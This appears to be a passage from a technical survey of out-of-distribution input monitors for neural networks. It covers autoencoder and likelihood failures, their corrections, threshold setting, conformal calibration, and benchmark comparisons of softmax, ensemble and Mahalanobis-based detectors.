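The test was too easy to show much. The researchers made the foggy images by laying fog over the sunny test images, so all of them differed from the familiar images in the same obvious way, and a simple measurement of contrast might have told the two apart just as well. City streets also differ from a highway across most of the picture. A harder test would include thin mist, or a strange object on an otherwise ordinary road.

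The experiment did not include a driving network either, so it could not show how many of a network's errors the supervisor would catch or how often it would reject images the network could handle.

### Foreign images that are easy to rebuild

*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) points out that an autoencoder's error should ideally rise as images become less probable under the training distribution. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because it makes the error low on familiar images without requiring it to be high on others.

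*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows the problem with simple data. Suppose every training example is a pair of equal numbers between 0 and 1, such as (0.3, 0.3). A linear autoencoder with a single number as its code can learn to store the average and output it twice. It rebuilds (1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.25, but rebuilds (1000, 1000) perfectly. In general, a linear autoencoder rebuilds some inputs perfectly at any distance from the training data.

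Autoencoders with ReLU units can behave the same way because, like the classifiers in Hein and colleagues' proof, they may become linear beyond the range of the training data.

Bouman and Heskes also found the fault in an image autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They searched its codes for images that it rebuilt well and found one that resembled none of the three digits. The autoencoder rebuilt this image with an error of 0.014, while its lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Another autoencoder, trained on 0 and 1, rebuilt a mixture of the two with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for real digits.

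Not every autoencoder had the fault. It depended on the digits and the random starting weights. Sometimes it disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. A supervisor may therefore pass its tests and still accept an obvious anomaly later. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for foreign images that the autoencoder rebuilds well.

The opposite error is also possible, because an autoencoder can lose features that only one group of familiar inputs has, according to *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026). The paper concludes that researchers still have a poor understanding of when these detectors are reliable.

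### Foreign images with high likelihood

Likelihood is an appealing score because it directly estimates how probable an image is under the training distribution. Several kinds of generative model, which learn to produce new examples like their training data, can compute or approximate it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this score in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, which computes exact likelihoods by converting images into simple random noise through reversible steps.

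The table gives their results in bits per pixel value, −log₂ p(x) / D. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so foreign images would have to get more bits than familiar ones for the supervisor to be useful.

| Glow trained on | Test images | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Clothing | 2.958 |
| | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 |
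| | House numbers | 2.389 |
| | Images of one flat colour | 0.589 |

The foreign images had fewer bits per pixel value in every case. A difference of 1.075 bits per value over 3,072 values means that the model assigned a typical house-number image about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical photograph from its training distribution. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs. Two other kinds of generative model also assigned higher likelihoods to the foreign images, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference.

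Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the house numbers "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less, so they lie closer to the centre, where the density is high. Reducing any image's contrast moves it towards the centre, and doing this raised the likelihood of both datasets.

A better model would not necessarily solve the problem. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a formula from earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. With P for the familiar distribution, Q for the foreign one and p for the model, the average advantage of familiar inputs is

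E_P[log p(x)] − E_Q[log p(x)] = KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p) + H(Q) − H(P)

KL measures how far the model is from each distribution, and the entropy H measures how spread out each distribution is. Suppose both distributions are bell curves with the same centre, but the familiar one has a standard deviation of 1 and the foreign one 0.5. If the model matches the familiar distribution exactly, KL(P ‖ p) is 0, KL(Q ‖ p) is 0.318 and H(Q) − H(P) is −0.693. The total is 0.318 − 0 − 0.693 = −0.375, so even a perfect model gives foreign inputs a higher likelihood on average.

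Li and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They trained generative models of various sizes on photographs of faces, and the better models were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

The problem also occurs outside photography. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a model of brain recordings gave high likelihoods to segments in which every channel was flat. A supervisor based on these likelihoods could accept a recording with no signal.

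### Correcting the likelihood

One correction is to treat likelihoods that are too high as suspect. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, point out that familiar inputs may not lie where the density is highest. For example, if 3,072 numbers are each drawn from a bell curve centered on 0 with standard deviation 1, the most probable single outcome is all zeros, but a real sample almost always lies about 55 units away from it. Their test therefore checks whether likelihoods are typical of the training data. However, it works on batches of inputs of the same type, so it is a poor fit for a monitor that must judge one image at a time.

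Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, blame the simplicity of the images. They measured it by how small an ordinary image compressor could make each file. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was stronger than −0.9, so the file size alone would have worked about as well, or as badly, as the likelihood. They therefore subtract it:

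s(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x)

where L(x) is the compressed size in bits per pixel value. A flat image now gets little credit for its high likelihood, because any compressor would also find it easy. The table shows how the correction changed the AUROC of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10.

| Foreign images | Likelihood alone | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
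| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 |

The correction works best on images that are much simpler than the training data. It helps less with CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10. With a different generative model, it lowered the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet from 0.642 to 0.589.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute the failure to the background instead. Handwritten digits have more black pixels than pictures of clothing, and black pixels are easy to predict. They trained a second model on images with randomly changed pixels, which destroyed the objects but preserved the general background statistics. Subtracting the second model's log-likelihood from the first's raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for digits against clothing, and from 0.095 to 0.931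 for house numbers against CIFAR-10. They chose the settings using other unfamiliar images.

The method also helped with a more practical task, recognising DNA from classes of bacteria discovered after the training data ended. The AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.755, compared with 0.695 for an ensemble of 20 classifiers. A supervisor without access to the classifier can therefore beat an ensemble, although an AUROC of 0.755 still means many mistakes.

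*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) explains that both corrections compare the familiar distribution with an assumed distribution of foreign inputs. They therefore depend on a guess about what the foreign inputs will be. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), one version of the likelihood ratio detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.947, but this fell to 0.312 when the images were 1.8 times as bright. *Resultant* (2024) shows that the ratio improves the average separation only if the background model gives foreign images a higher likelihood than familiar ones.

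Kim and Yoon propose adding random noise to each image before computing its likelihood, with more noise for images that look less like stored training images. A separate pretrained network measures the resemblance. The method restored the expected order on ten pairs of datasets, but it worked about as well when the model received only the noise. The useful information evidently came from the comparison with stored images, so an engineer could reasonably try using that comparison as the score.

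In *Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in AD*, Keser et al. use such a comparison for self-driving cars. A large pretrained vision model extracts features from each camera image, and the supervisor compares them with those of the training images to detect fog or unfamiliar objects such as animals. This resembles the nearest-neighbour supervisor, except that the features come from a separate network.

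### Checking brightness, colour and edges

The simplest input-only supervisor needs no learned model. The engineer measures a few properties of every training image, records the usual range of each and rejects any input outside one of the ranges. Typical properties are:

- **Brightness:** the average pixel value.
- **Saturation:** how strong the colours are.
- **Entropy:** how evenly the pixels are spread over the possible grey levels. An image of one flat colour has an entropy of 0.
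- **Edges:** the share of pixels where brightness changes sharply, which falls when an image is blurred or foggy.

Monitoring tools such as Deepchecks already measure brightness and contrast to detect drift across a whole dataset, and the same measurements can screen single images. WhyLabs, a monitoring company, gives the example of software that scales pixel values to between 0 and 1 when the network is built for a larger range, so the network receives almost black images. A brightness check would catch this fault, and a colour check could reveal swapped red and blue channels.

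These checks reject the flat images that likelihood scores accept, because a flat image has an entropy of 0, which is outside the usual range. They also produce readable rules that engineers can include in the operating conditions. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes estimating the expected inputs from the training set as one way to define those conditions.

False alarms from separate checks can add up. If each of four ranges excludes 1% of ordinary images, together they reject between 1% and 4%, depending on how much the rejected images overlap. A more serious problem is that the checks don't measure what the picture shows, so a dinosaur photographed in ordinary light would pass all four.

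### Independence from the network

The main advantage of an input-only supervisor is that it doesn't need access to the network, so an engineer can add one to a network whose supplier keeps the weights secret. It also stays the same when someone retrains the network on the same data, whereas a supervisor that reads activations needs testing again. If the training data change, the engineer has to update the input-only supervisor too.

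Because the supervisor sees only the input, it cannot detect the network's own faults. It would accept an ordinary photograph of a frog even if the network labelled it "ship". It can also reject images that the network handles well. In *SENA*, Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues therefore check the network's activations for signs of an unreliable prediction.

In the SelfOracle experiment, the variational autoencoder monitored all three steering networks on the same tracks and in the same kinds of weather. One network, Chauffeur, had 121 failures that the autoencoder could have predicted, while the other two had 196 and 209. At the 5% setting, 20% of the alarms for Chauffeur came before a failure, compared with about 33% and 32% for the others. Chauffeur coped better with the unfamiliar conditions, but the autoencoder had no information about that, so a larger share of the alarms for Chauffeur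 were false.

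## Setting the threshold and scoring the monitored system

The engineer must set a threshold for a monitor's scores before the monitor can reject anything. Engineers usually choose an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 5%, and find the threshold that produces it on held-back familiar data, because familiar inputs are much easier to collect than bad ones. This procedure doesn't show what share of bad inputs the monitor will catch. Weiss and Tonella nevertheless advise against trying every threshold on a set of good and bad inputs and keeping the one with the best balance of false alarms and misses. Engineers usually have no bad inputs in advance, or only a few that may not resemble those the system will meet.

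### Empirical quantiles and fitted curves

The simplest method is to sort the validation scores and take a quantile. With 1,000 validation images and a 5% false-alarm target, the threshold is the 950th lowest score, which leaves 50 images above it. The images must not come from the training set, because a network usually looks more certain about examples it has already seen, and the threshold would be too low. If the monitor is meant to catch errors, only images the network got right should count, since rejecting a wrong answer isn't a false alarm.

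Using a quantile to set the threshold is unreliable when the target alarm rate is very low. For a target of 1 in 10,000, a set of 1,000 images offers little guidance beyond its highest score.

Stocco and colleagues avoided this limit in SelfOracle by fitting a gamma distribution to the autoencoder's errors. If the error at each pixel follows a bell curve centred on zero, the sum of the squared errors roughly follows a gamma distribution. They chose the shape and rate that made the observed errors most probable, then set the threshold at

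t = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

where F is the cumulative distribution and ε is the target rate. The curve that put the 1% threshold at about 0.065 gives about 0.056 for a 5% target and 0.076 for 0.1%.

The curve gives a threshold for any target false-alarm rate, however low, but it is least reliable in the far tail, where there are few observations to check it against. In normal driving, three of the autoencoders had false-alarm rates within a percentage point of the 5% target. At the 1% target, two of those three had rates of only 0.2%. Stocco and colleagues also report that the monitor caught almost no failures at still lower targets.

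### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration adjusts the quantile for the limited number of validation inputs, and in return gives an exact guarantee. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets out the procedure for detecting outliers:

1. Score n familiar inputs that played no part in training the network or the monitor.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
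3. Set the threshold t at score number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the target false alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Reject any new input that scores above t.

For a new input x from the same distribution as the calibration inputs,

P(s(x) > t) ≤ α

This holds for any monitor and any distribution of scores, because the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list. With 100 calibration inputs and a 5% target, the threshold is the 96th lowest score, and a new familiar input has a 5 in 101 chance (4.95%) of scoring above it. The ordinary quantile would use the 95th score, which raises the chance to 6 in 101 (5.9%). A 1% target needs at least 99 calibration inputs. With fewer, the formula gives a position past the highest score, so the monitor can never reject anything.

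The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. For one particular set, the true false alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters l and n + 1 − l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. In the example with 100 inputs, the true rate has about a 9% chance of exceeding 8%. With 1,000 inputs and a 10% target, the true rate usually lies between 8% and 12%.

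Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this on photographed house numbers. They drew 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 images and measured the false alarm rate of each set's threshold on the remaining 520,000 or so images. The rates varied almost exactly as the theory predicts. For certification, they recommend a stricter correction from *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), which gives an upper bound on the false alarm rate at every threshold. The bound holds for the calibration set in use, with a probability the engineer chooses.

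The guarantee also averages over inputs. If 10% of a car's calibration images show night scenes, a 5% false alarm rate could mean that the monitor rejects half of the night images and none of the others. Calibrating a separate threshold for each group fixes this, if the system can tell which group an input belongs to.

The guarantee also does not limit how many foreign inputs the monitor misses. A monitor that assigned scores at random would satisfy it, but with a 5% false-alarm target would catch only about 5% of foreign inputs.

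### When conditions change

The calibration inputs and the new input must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A change in conditions breaks this requirement. Suppose an engineer calibrates a monitor on equal numbers of day and night images, and it rejects 1% of the day images and 9% of the night images. Its false alarm rate is 5% on that mixture but 9% in a car that drives only at night. In SelfOracle's tests, the best autoencoder's false alarm rate at the 5% setting rose from 4.6% in normal conditions to 11.9% in altered ones.

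If the engineer knows how the mixture has changed, weighting can restore the guarantee. Each calibration score receives the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

which is how much more common that kind of input has become. For the car that drives only at night, day images get a weight of 0 and night images a weight of 2. For gradual drift, the engineer can give more weight to recent scores. This is riskier for a monitor than for most other uses of conformal methods, because recent inputs may include foreign ones. If their scores enter the calibration set unchecked, the threshold rises and the monitor learns to accept them.

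### What a false alarm rate means in operation

A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If the monitor judges every frame separately, a 1% false alarm rate gives 1,080 false alarms an hour. Getting only one an hour would require a rate of about 0.0009%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so false alarms tend to come in bursts and would cause fewer than 1,080 separate interruptions. Averaging over several frames removes isolated false alarms. SelfOracle's 4.6% false alarm rate, which Stocco and colleagues measured over windows of about three seconds, still amounts to roughly 55 false alarms in an hour of normal driving, or two or three at the stricter setting.

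Because neighbouring frames are similar, they are also not exchangeable with frames from a new drive. Robotics researchers therefore often calibrate on whole runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes using the highest score in each successful run as one calibration score. The target then limits the share of successful runs that contain any false alarm, and 19 runs are enough for a 5% target. The paper calls this simple but conservative, since a brief peak at one stage of a task raises the threshold for every stage. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) instead varies the threshold over time by adding a margin to the average score at each moment of the successful runs.

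Calibrating on whole runs does not protect against changes between runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that hardware wear, sensor drift and different operators can invalidate the guarantee. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), scores on successful runs looked similar for familiar and new tasks. This suggests that a threshold can transfer to new tasks, although the guarantee did not cover them.

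When foreign inputs are rare, most alarms can also be false, even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is foreign and that a monitor catches 95% of foreign inputs with a 5% false alarm rate. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 foreign ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones, so only 1.9% of its 5,090 alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

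The monitor is still useful in this example because only about 1 in 19,000 of the inputs it accepts is foreign. Whether that justifies 4,995 false alarms depends on what the system does after each one.

### Does tuning on known threats help with unknown ones?

An engineer could also tune the threshold on bad inputs that are easy to obtain, such as blurred images, and hope that it works for other kinds. Dang, Delmas and colleagues tested this idea in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024). They built 24 monitors, one for each combination of three image datasets, two network architectures and four scores (softmax confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box). They tested how well each monitor rejected the network's errors under nine threats: three sets of new classes, three kinds of altered image and three adversarial attacks.

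For each of the 216 combinations of monitor and threat, the researchers tuned the threshold on four sets of images:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and the threat used in the test
- familiar images and the other eight threats
- familiar images and all nine threats

They then tested every threshold on separate familiar images mixed with the chosen threat.

They also compared two criteria for the best threshold. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of errors caught and the share of rejections that are justified. In its plain form, it chose a threshold that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments, so they balanced the tuning data by repeating examples of the rarer kind. The other criterion was the g-mean:

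g-mean = √(share of errors caught × share of correct answers accepted)

Tuning on the threat used in the test worked best. Including the other eight threats in the tuning data improved the results on an unseen threat when the threshold was chosen using F1, but worsened them when it was chosen using the g-mean. When the researchers compared the better version of each approach, tuning on familiar images alone gave a higher g-mean than including the other eight threats, with no significant difference in F1. When the tuning data already included those eight, adding the tested threat made no significant difference because its images were such a small part of the mixture.

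One case with Mahalanobis distance on a CIFAR-10 network under an adversarial attack shows how much the choice matters. The monitor's AUROC was 0.848 throughout.

| Tuning images | Criterion | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | Balanced F1 | 97.1% | 45.1% |
| Familiar only | g-mean | 90.9% | 31.9% |
| Familiar and this attack | Balanced F1 | 90.9% | 31.9% |
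| Familiar and this attack | g-mean | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Familiar and other threats | Balanced F1 | 93.7% | 35.1% |
| Familiar and other threats | g-mean | 61.3% | 15.7% |

Dang and colleagues picked this case because its results varied the most, so the differences are usually smaller.

Dang and colleagues advise engineers who cannot predict the threats to tune on familiar images with the g-mean. This method uses the network's mistakes on those images as examples of what to reject, whereas fixing a false alarm rate does not. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) had already used such mistakes to stand in for unfamiliar images, and found that this made thresholds stricter than necessary. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, the g-mean method gave better balanced scores than a threshold set to accept 95% of correct answers.

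However, the g-mean weights the two shares equally, no matter how rare errors are. In the case above, it led the monitor to reject almost a third of the correct answers, too many for most working systems. An engineer with a firm limit on false alarms should still start from that limit.

Another way to tune the threshold without foreign data is to treat each familiar class as foreign in turn. *Continual Improvement of Threshold-Based Novelty Detection* (2023) trains a model on the remaining classes, finds the best threshold for detecting the missing one, and averages the thresholds. With ten classes, this means training ten extra models.

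### How a high AUROC can hide a useless threshold

AUROC alone is not enough, as two hypothetical monitors show. Monitor A scores 10% of good inputs above every bad input and the other 90% below every bad input. Monitor B scores 90% of bad inputs above every good input and the other 10% below. Both have an AUROC of 0.90, but at a 5% false alarm rate, monitor A catches no bad inputs and monitor B catches at least 90% of them.

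Real monitors can show a milder form of the same fault. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN on a CIFAR-10 network. ODIN's AUROC on images of house numbers was 0.899, but it missed 50.9% of those images when the threshold was set for 5% false alarms. At the same threshold, it missed only 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet images.

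They also criticise the common practice of choosing a new threshold for each foreign dataset. With a threshold chosen for house numbers, ODIN missed 18.5% of them and had the same false alarm rate, but a deployed system has to use one threshold for all inputs. They recommend setting the threshold using familiar data, or a foreign dataset kept out of the final test, and reporting both kinds of error at that threshold.

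### Scoring the network and monitor together

Users experience the combined result of the network and the monitor, which a risk-coverage curve shows at every threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs that the monitor accepts, and risk is the share of accepted inputs that the network gets wrong. In the earlier example of six images, suppose the network reads the three digits correctly and any answer to a foreign image counts as wrong. Accepting only the two least suspect images gives a coverage of 33% and a risk of 0. Accepting the letter B as well raises coverage to 50% and risk to 33%, and accepting all six images raises coverage to 100% and risk to 50%.

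Henriksson and colleagues drew this curve in 2019 for a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 91.9%, using softmax confidence as the supervisor. They mixed the familiar test images with an equal number from Tiny ImageNet and counted every answer to a foreign image as an error. The supervisor's AUROC was 0.857, but restoring 91.9% accuracy meant cutting coverage to 23%, when a perfect detector of foreign images would have kept 50%. Some errors remained even among the images with the lowest anomaly scores, so no threshold removed all the foreign images without rejecting everything. The test was harsher than it should have been because Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have overlapping classes.

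Weiss and Tonella condense one point on the curve into a single number, the S-score. With A for accuracy on accepted inputs and C for coverage,

S_β = (1 + β²)AC / (β²A + C)

At β = 1, this score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of inputs accepted. An accuracy of 0.96 with 49% of inputs accepted gives 2 × 0.96 × 0.49 / (0.96 + 0.49) = 0.65. A β below 1 gives more weight to accuracy. For regression, a prediction error rescaled to between 0 and 1 replaces accuracy.

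Weiss and Tonella used β = 1 for their rankings. Applying the formula to their results on corrupted digits, with a 10% false alarm target, shows how much that choice matters.

| System | Accuracy on accepted inputs | Coverage | S-score, β = 1 | S-score, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, no monitor | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Plain network, softmax confidence | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
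| Ensemble, variation ratio | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

With β = 1, the system with no monitor scores best, even though it gets almost a quarter of its answers wrong, but the order reverses when β = 0.25. Before comparing monitors, engineers should therefore choose β based on how harmful a wrong answer is relative to a rejected one. They should also include the unmonitored network in the comparison.

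For a moving system, the score should also reflect how early the alarm comes. Detection time alone is misleading, because a monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every run detects every failure immediately. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) therefore compares detection times only among monitors that flag at least 40% of failed runs and raise no alarm on at least 40% of successful ones.

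### What each fallback needs

A system can stop safely only if it can reach a safe state in time. SelfOracle's tests left more than four seconds for this. At the simulator's top speed of 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 54 metres in four seconds, and at motorway speed it would cover more than twice that. A car that stopped 55 times an hour because of false alarms would be unsafe and useless, and on a motorway even one unnecessary stop is dangerous.

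A simpler controller lets the system keep working, but it has to cope with the conditions that triggered the alarm. The conventional controller in Englund and Verikas's printing press could do this because it corrected the measured printing result without relying on the learned model. A backup driving program that uses the same camera as the network may fail in the same fog, so it needs another source of information, such as radar. The system also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If the network resumes as soon as the score drops below the alarm threshold, control may switch back and forth several times a second, which a lower threshold for resuming prevents.

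A reviewer needs time, enough information to judge each input and a manageable number of alarms. In the example with 1 foreign input in 1,000, a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each alarm would work for about 42 hours to find 95 foreign inputs. A reviewer who sees that almost every alarm is false may also stop looking carefully. If an image is too dark or blurred for a person to read, the system has to request a new one.

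The threshold should also depend on how much harm an unnecessary fallback does. In the same example, there are about 53 false alarms for every correct one, so the fallback is worthwhile only if stopping one bad prediction does more than 53 times as much good as an unnecessary interruption does harm. That could easily be true when a doctor's second look catches a tumour the network missed, but it is unlikely for a mislabelled holiday photograph.

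## Comparing detection on still images

Both kinds of monitor have to score the same images for a direct comparison. Weiss and colleagues ran one of the broadest such tests, with 16 monitors, four network designs and two image sets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They trained every network five times. Each monitor had to separate ordinary test images from ambiguous, adversarial, corrupted or invalid ones.

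The table gives the average AUROC for five of the monitors. Dropout and the ensembles of 20 networks use the mean softmax score. "Mahalanobis surprise" is the version of surprise adequacy that uses Mahalanobis distance.

| Images | Kind of input | Softmax confidence | Dropout | Ensemble | Mahalanobis surprise | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ambiguous | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
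| | Adversarial | 0.79 | 0.79 | not tested | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | Corrupted | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| | Invalid | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Clothing | Ambiguous | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| | Adversarial | 0.61 | 0.61 | not tested | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| | Corrupted | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | Invalid | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles performed much like plain softmax confidence. They were excellent at detecting ambiguous images and weaker on all other types, whereas Mahalanobis surprise was weaker on ambiguous images than on the others.

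### Why the rankings reverse

The result for ambiguous images depends partly on the training data, which included such images. Training on shapes that could be either of two digits tends to make a network split its output between them, which softmax-based monitors can easily detect. It also makes such shapes familiar, so distance-based supervisors are unlikely to reject them. The AUROC of 0.31 means that an ambiguous digit usually got a lower anomaly score than an ordinary one. Distance-based supervisors might do better on ambiguous images if the training data contained none.

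The autoencoder detects invalid images better when they are more complex than its training images. An autoencoder trained on digits has learned only simple strokes, so it rebuilds clothing badly and detects it almost perfectly. An autoencoder trained on clothing has learned enough detail to rebuild digits well, and its AUROC falls to 0.49, no better than chance. Nalisnick and colleagues' likelihood scores also failed when the model was trained on clothing and tested on digits.

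The ensemble also did badly on digits shown to a clothing classifier. Weiss and colleagues suggest feature collapse as the cause. But Mahalanobis surprise, which is computed from activations, still reached 0.95, so the activations evidently kept a difference between digits and clothing that the softmax output lost. Any feature collapse can therefore only have been partial, and it doesn't explain why the ensemble of 20 networks scored lower than a single network, at 0.64 compared with 0.73.

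Scoring by mutual information, which measures only disagreement among the sampled predictions, raised dropout's AUROC on invalid clothing inputs from 0.77 to 0.86 but lowered it on ambiguous clothing from 0.91 to 0.73. The ensemble's AUROC on ambiguous clothing fell from 0.90 to 0.57.

On adversarial images, the result depends on the attack. A minimal attack stops as soon as the network picks the wrong class, while the network's confidence is still low, so softmax-based monitors can detect it. Weiss and colleagues point out that a stronger attack could push confidence in the wrong class close to 100%. They left ensembles out of the adversarial test because they had calculated the attacks against single networks.

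Retraining rarely changed the results much. The standard deviation across the five runs averaged 0.015, far smaller than the gaps between the two kinds of monitor on ambiguous and invalid images. The datasets are a greater concern because both contain small, simple greyscale pictures.

### Ambiguity in photographs

The weakness of Mahalanobis distance on ambiguous inputs also appears in ordinary photographs. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 18 methods on ImageNet, including dropout, deep ensembles and Mahalanobis distance. They measured ambiguity by how much human annotators disagreed about each image's label, so they needed no generated pictures. The rank correlation between a method's score and the annotators' disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46 for almost every method, but about zero for Mahalanobis distance.

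Mahalanobis distance was the best method at recognising slightly corrupted photographs, but the comparison was unfair because the researchers had tuned only this method on those corruptions at that strength. Its advantage disappeared when they made the corruption one step stronger. A related distance-based method that uses spectral normalisation came last, with an AUROC of 0.675.

Mahalanobis distance also failed to separate the network's right and wrong answers on ordinary photographs. Most of the other methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of the plain network's on this task, so dropout and ensembles gained little.

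An ensemble can produce two scores. The average entropy of its members is meant to measure ambiguity, and their mutual information is meant to measure unfamiliarity. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the two scores ranked images in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all 12 methods that produce both. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45. An engineer therefore can't rely on these scores to tell ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones when choosing a fallback.

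### Errors and foreign images in one test

Ensembles did best in a benchmark that required monitors to catch both misclassified images and foreign ones. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, call both kinds "unknown". Their first test uses CIFAR-100, whose classes are grouped into 20 families of five, such as flowers or large carnivores. They trained networks on two classes from each family and used the other three as closely related foreign classes. Scenes, house numbers, textures and random noise served as more distant foreign images. A second test uses 200 ImageNet classes, with 200 related classes and photographs of food, objects and places as foreign images.

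They compared ten methods, including an ensemble of five networks and dropout with 50 passes. The table gives AUROC for foreign images.

| Familiar classes | Foreign images | Softmax confidence | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 from CIFAR-100 | Related classes | 0.722 | 0.724 | 0.755 |
| | House numbers | 0.749 | 0.792 | 0.814 |
| | Scenes | 0.705 | 0.685 | 0.726 |
| | Textures | 0.707 | 0.688 | 0.775 |
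| | Noise | 0.721 | 0.654 | 0.950 |
| 200 from ImageNet | Related classes | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| | Food | 0.807 | 0.800 | 0.807 |
| | Objects | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.870 |
| | Places | 0.833 | 0.832 | 0.849 |

Dropout beat plain confidence in four of the nine comparisons, but its lead exceeded 0.01 only on house numbers. It was somewhat more useful for catching ordinary mistakes. The ensemble matched or beat both in every row, although its lead on food was negligible.

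Several supervisors designed to detect foreign images made it harder to detect ordinary mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured this by averaging the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. On the CIFAR images, the average risk was 0.047 for the ensemble, 0.075 for softmax confidence, 0.089 for ODIN and 0.163 for OpenMax. ODIN and OpenMax change the softmax outputs to set foreign images apart, which also disturbs the ranking of familiar images.

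However, the ensemble was not compared with the strongest distance-based supervisors. The benchmark omits nearest neighbours, and Kim and colleagues dropped Mahalanobis distance after a preliminary test. Earlier work had reported an AUROC of 0.982 for Mahalanobis distance on a popular set of scene images, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. Those images contained noise from careless resizing, which made them easy to recognise as unfamiliar. When Kim and colleagues resized the images properly and used their 40 familiar classes, the AUROC was 0.518. This exposed a serious fault in earlier tests, but it is a weak reason to exclude a method that may do better on other images.

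### Near and far foreign images

Researchers call unfamiliar images "near" if they resemble the training images and "far" if they are obviously different. For a classifier of dog breeds, a new breed is near and a photograph of a texture is far. A classifier that only has to tell dogs from cats doesn't need to reject the new breed.

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) puts 35 methods in one benchmark and reports results for near and far images separately. When CIFAR-10 is the familiar data, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are near, while digits, clothing, textures and places are far. When CIFAR-100 is the familiar data, CIFAR-10 replaces it as a near dataset. The table gives AUROC, with the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 in the last column.

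| Monitor | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.869 | 0.896 | 0.801 | 0.776 | 77.1% |
| Dropout | 0.873 | 0.904 | 0.801 | 0.794 | 77.1% |
| Ensemble | 0.906 | 0.932 | 0.827 | 0.807 | 80.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.665 | 0.888 | 0.514 | 0.701 | 75.8% |
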